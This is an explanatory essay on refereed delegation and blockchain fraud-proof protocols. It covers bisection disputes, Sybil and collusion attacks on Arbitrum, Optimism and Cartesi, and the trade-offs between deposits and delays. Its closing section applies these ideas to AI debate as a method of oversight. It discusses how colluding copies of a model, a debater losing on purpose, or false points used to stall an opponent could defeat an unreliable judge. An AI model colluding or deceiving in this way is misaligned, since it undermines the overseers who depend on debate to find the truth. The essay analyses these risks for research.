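*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation, a method in which a client gives a computation to several servers without trusting any of them. The computation is a series of steps, each of which changes the contents of a machine's memory by a fixed rule. Everyone agrees on the rule and the starting state, so only one sequence of memory states is correct.

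Suppose a computation has 1,024 steps. Alice reports the true final state and Bob a false one. The referee asks both for the state of the machine after step 512. If their answers match, they first disagree somewhere in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each question halves the disputed stretch, so ten questions narrow it to a single step. If Bob's version first departs from Alice's at step 700, the questions concern steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. Alice and Bob now agree on the state after step 699 but not after step 700, so the referee carries out step 700 and sees who is right.

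Changing his answers doesn't help Bob. At every stage, he and Alice agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. Alice always answers truthfully, so the agreed state is correct, and the next step from it must lead to her answer.

A dispute over a computation of a billion steps needs only 30 halvings. Because the state can be very large, claimants send the referee a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the whole memory. In practice, nobody can find two different states with the same hash. A claimant can prove what one part of the memory contains without sending the rest.

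The journal article *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives the guarantee for any number of servers. The client finds the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if all the others agree on a false answer. As in doubly-efficient debate, the honest party's replies work against any opponent, including a coalition.

With many claimants, the referee can find the first step on which they disagree, run that step, and remove everyone whose next state is wrong. It repeats this until the remaining claimants agree. Alternatively, every claimant can dispute with every rival at the same time.

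### False claims under many names

The guarantee assumes that the honest claimant can keep answering, which is a strong assumption on a blockchain. Ethereum is a public ledger run by computers that all repeat the same calculations, which makes it reliable but slow. Optimistic rollups run transactions elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum. A result becomes final if nobody challenges it within about a week. If somebody does, a program on Ethereum referees the dispute. Anyone who gets a false result accepted could steal users' deposits.

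If entry is open, one attacker can mount a Sybil attack by entering many times under different names, each with its own false result. Suppose an attacker makes 1,023 false claims and each dispute takes a week. Settling the disputes one after another could take almost 20 years, while settling them together would require the honest claimant to conduct all of them in the same week. The true result still wins if the honest claimant has enough time, computing power and money, but it loses by default if the claimant runs out of any of these.

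In a knockout tournament, the honest claimant plays only ten matches when there are 1,024 claims and 20 when there are a million, but Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, explain why the plain version fails. Suppose Carol reports the same final state as Alice. The two have nothing to dispute, so one of them must eventually speak for both. If that is Carol, and she is secretly working with Bob, she can give a false answer about step 512 and lose on purpose, which also eliminates Alice's true result.

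Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe in *BoLD* how colluders could have used this trick against the first protocol of Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups. One colluder backs a false result while the others back the true one. They arrange for the first to face the others before any honest claimant, and each of the others loses as slowly as possible. With N colluders, this delays the result by roughly 2N challenge periods of about a week each. Arbitrum therefore let only a small group of approved claimants, called validators, take part.

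Nehab and Teixeira solve the problem by making claimants commit to the entire history at the start. A claimant computes the hash of the state after every step, then repeatedly combines neighbouring hashes in pairs until one remains. During the search, every answer must come with a proof that it fits this commitment. If Carol submits the same commitment as Alice, the referee will accept only true answers from her. If she commits to a different history with the same ending, her claim is separate and its defeat does not affect Alice.

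The referee can therefore merge identical claims, and anyone can defend any of them. A true claim can then lose only if nobody answers for it before the deadline, so at least one honest claimant has to keep watching the dispute.

In a test, Nehab and Teixeira set one honest participant against 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a computation of electricity bills for 100 households, which took about 10 billion instructions. The honest participant won, and the tournament took 128 minutes on one 48-core machine. Recording a hash after every instruction would have been too slow, so the participants first recorded one about every 17 million instructions. Once a dispute had narrowed to the interval between two hashes, a smaller tournament used more closely spaced hashes within that interval, and so on through four levels.

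### All against all

Alvarez and colleagues work at Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum. Their protocol, also called BoLD, uses the same kind of commitment but has no tournament. The honest side answers all the false claims at once. Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival claim contests it, and the protocol combines these timers to find the winner. A dispute lasts at most two challenge periods, however many false claims there are.

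With eight false claims and one true one, a tournament needs four rounds, which take about four weeks. If the attacker can also delay honest messages to Ethereum for up to a week in total, the tournament takes at least five weeks. BoLD takes one week without delays and two with them. The difference is greater when claimants record only some of the steps. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that, with two levels of detail, eight false claims could make a tournament last 16 weeks, while BoLD would still finish in two.

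BoLD's drawback is that the honest side's effort can grow in proportion to the number of false claims, whereas in a tournament it grows with the logarithm of that number.

### What deposits add

All these systems require a deposit from anyone who makes a claim. Losers forfeit their deposits, while the winning side gets its money back and may also receive compensation from the forfeited deposits. In a tournament against 1,023 false claims, an honest claimant could collect 1,023 deposits after paying for ten matches. Deposits also make it expensive to enter many times. But a large deposit keeps out honest people with little money, and the guarantee depends on at least one honest person taking part.

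*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) compares the designs under an attack in which the adversary spends 3 million ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The table shows what the honest side would need, all of which it would get back afterwards.

| Design | Deposit | Other costs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tournament, one level** | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| **Dave** | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
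| **BoLD, one level** | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| **BoLD, three levels** | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |

Nehab and colleagues developed both the tournament and Dave for Cartesi, a rival of Arbitrum, so their choice of scenario may favour their own designs. The comparison still shows the trade-off between money and time. In an ordinary tournament, one missed deadline eliminates a claim, so every match must allow for a full week of delayed messages. Dave shortens the tournament by using 18-hour rounds, which it can do because it eliminates a claim only after the claim has lost more rounds than delayed messages could explain.

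Three-level BoLD is expensive because each false claim at one level can force the honest side to make a deposit at the next. Arbitrum therefore recommends smaller deposits at each finer level, starting with 3,600 ETH to post a result, then 555 ETH and 79 ETH. An attacker has to risk 3,600 ETH to make the honest side add 555 ETH, a ratio that Arbitrum puts at 6.46 to 1 with transaction fees included. Someone willing to lose $1 billion could therefore force the defenders to find about $155 million, and the false claim would win if they couldn't.

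*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, by a contributor to Cartesi, argues that this danger is realistic because a successful attacker could take everything the rollup holds, while a successful defender only prevents the theft. Raising the ratio does not solve the problem, since by Arbitrum's estimate a ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH to open a challenge. Arbitrum responds that defenders can pool their money through a program on Ethereum without having to trust each other.

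Deposits also don't ensure that anyone checks the results. Checking wastes money if every claim is true, but false claims are profitable if nobody checks. Arbitrum cites research by Offchain Labs which found that, without a reward for checking, the only equilibrium has the players choosing at random. More checkers can make this worse. Suppose checking costs 1 and catching a false claim earns 100. A lone checker should check when more than 1% of claims are false, but if three checkers would split the 100, each should check only when more than 3% are false.

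### Arbitrum, Optimism and Cartesi

BoLD went live for Arbitrum on 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that about $10 billion was then at stake, and that an honest party would need to send at most about 60 transactions in a challenge. Anyone can now post a result or challenge one. A result becomes final after 6.4 days if nobody challenges it, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD*. A challenge can add another 6.4 days, plus two days in which a Security Council can intervene, according to Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction*. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* lists the deposits for a challenge as 1,110 ETH, but elsewhere Arbitrum lists them as 555 and 79 ETH. Arbitrum doesn't endorse open participation on chains with other settings, because it chose the deposits and time limits for its main chain.

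Optimism, another large rollup, opened its disputes to everyone earlier, on 10 June 2024. Its claimants commit only to a state, not to the history that led to it. To stop anyone from losing on purpose, the system lets any participant attack or defend any claim, and a claim stands only if somebody has defeated every attack on it. Each move requires a deposit, which grows as the dispute approaches the final step. Nehab and colleagues cite an estimate that the honest side would need at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose, and a figure of 13.4% for BoLD.

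Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024) announced the launch and an audit of the dispute game planned for the following month. The audits found serious flaws. In August, the foundation that runs Optimism went back to letting only a trusted party post results, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024).

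*Upgrade Proposal #10*, which Mofi wrote on behalf of OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, lists the flaws, two of them rated high severity. One would have let an attacker defeat a true claim by submitting a record that ran one block too far. The other, a memory error in the simulated machine that checks the final step, could in theory have let an attacker run any code there, though OP Labs thought this infeasible. A less serious flaw could have made honest challengers lose their deposits even when the verdict was right. Nobody had exploited any of the flaws, and OP Labs planned the repair for 11 September 2024. The repair reset pending withdrawals, so some users had to wait almost twice as long for their money.

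None of these flaws contradicts the theorem about one honest claimant, because they were mistakes in the referee's software and the theorem assumes a referee that applies the rules correctly.

A search in December 2026 found no launch date for Cartesi's tournaments and no live dispute in them. The documents that Arbitrum and Optimism published about their systems don't describe any dispute fought by a dishonest claimant, though the public transaction records would show whether there have been any. If deposits deter dishonest claimants, such disputes should be rare, but then the hardest parts of the defence remain untested. Nobody would know whether strangers could raise a hundred million dollars within days, or whether their computers could keep up with thousands of simultaneous false claims. Arbitrum and Optimism have both kept a Security Council that can step in, so their safety has never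 depended on the dispute protocol alone.

A claimant can also avoid a dispute by supplying a validity proof, a mathematical proof that the referee can check directly. When Nehab and colleagues wrote in 2024, producing such a proof took many orders of magnitude more computing than the original calculation. They still use one for the final step in Dave. According to Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026), on 3 December 2026 Optimism released tools for using these proofs in disputes. The release alone does not show that withdrawals from Optimism's main chain now work differently.

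### From exact computations to open questions

These protocols work because the referee in a computation dispute can check the last step exactly, and because honest claimants who run the same computation produce identical histories. Debates about open questions lack both properties. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a related setting within computer science, in which a weak learner gets help from competing provers, and finds that the known protocols don't seem to apply to it directly.

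The following figures show the effect of an unreliable judge. **They are original calculations and do not come from any of these papers.** Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 5% of matches, and one true answer competes with 1,023 false ones and has to win every match. The table shows the results for a single judge and for five judges who err independently and decide each match by majority vote.

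| Format | Matches for the true answer | Chance of winning them all, one judge | Chance with five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tournament** | 10 | 60% | 99% |
| **All against all** | 1,023 | Almost zero | 31% |

All-against-all disputes are faster and end with the same verdict when the referee is perfect, but they give the true answer many more chances to lose when the judge is unreliable. Counting wins instead of eliminating losers would not solve this. The true answer would win about 972 of its 1,023 matches, but the attackers could let one false answer beat all the other false answers, giving it 1,022 wins.

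The rule in Dave is more promising. A judge could drop an answer only after several losses, so that one bad verdict would not eliminate the correct answer. However, this rule and the panel of five judges both help only if errors are at least partly independent, because hearing an argument again does not help if it misleads the judge every time.

Merging the claims of debaters who give the same answer is harder still. They may have reached it by different arguments, and one of them may be a colluder who plans to argue badly. The judge can't identify the colluder from the answer alone. If the judge lets one debater speak for everyone who gave that answer, the colluder can lose on behalf of an honest debater. If each debater keeps a separate case, and an answer wins when any one case for it succeeds, liars also get many chances to win with a false answer.

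If an argument is short enough to write out in full, debaters could instead commit to it at the start, as in doubly-efficient debate. This would let anyone defend the argument and prevent later changes to it. For longer arguments, cross-examination is a weaker substitute.

False identities are less of a problem when a developer runs the debate and chooses the debaters. But many copies of one model with a shared reward are much like one attacker using many names. Even a single debater can stall an opponent with false points.

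A developer could imitate deposits by reducing a debater's reward each time an opponent refutes one of its claims. An honest claimant in a computation dispute always gets the deposit back if it meets every deadline, but a debate judge can make mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, an honest debater would lose an average of 5% of the penalty for each true claim it makes. A high penalty would discourage false claims, but it could also teach honest debaters to say less.
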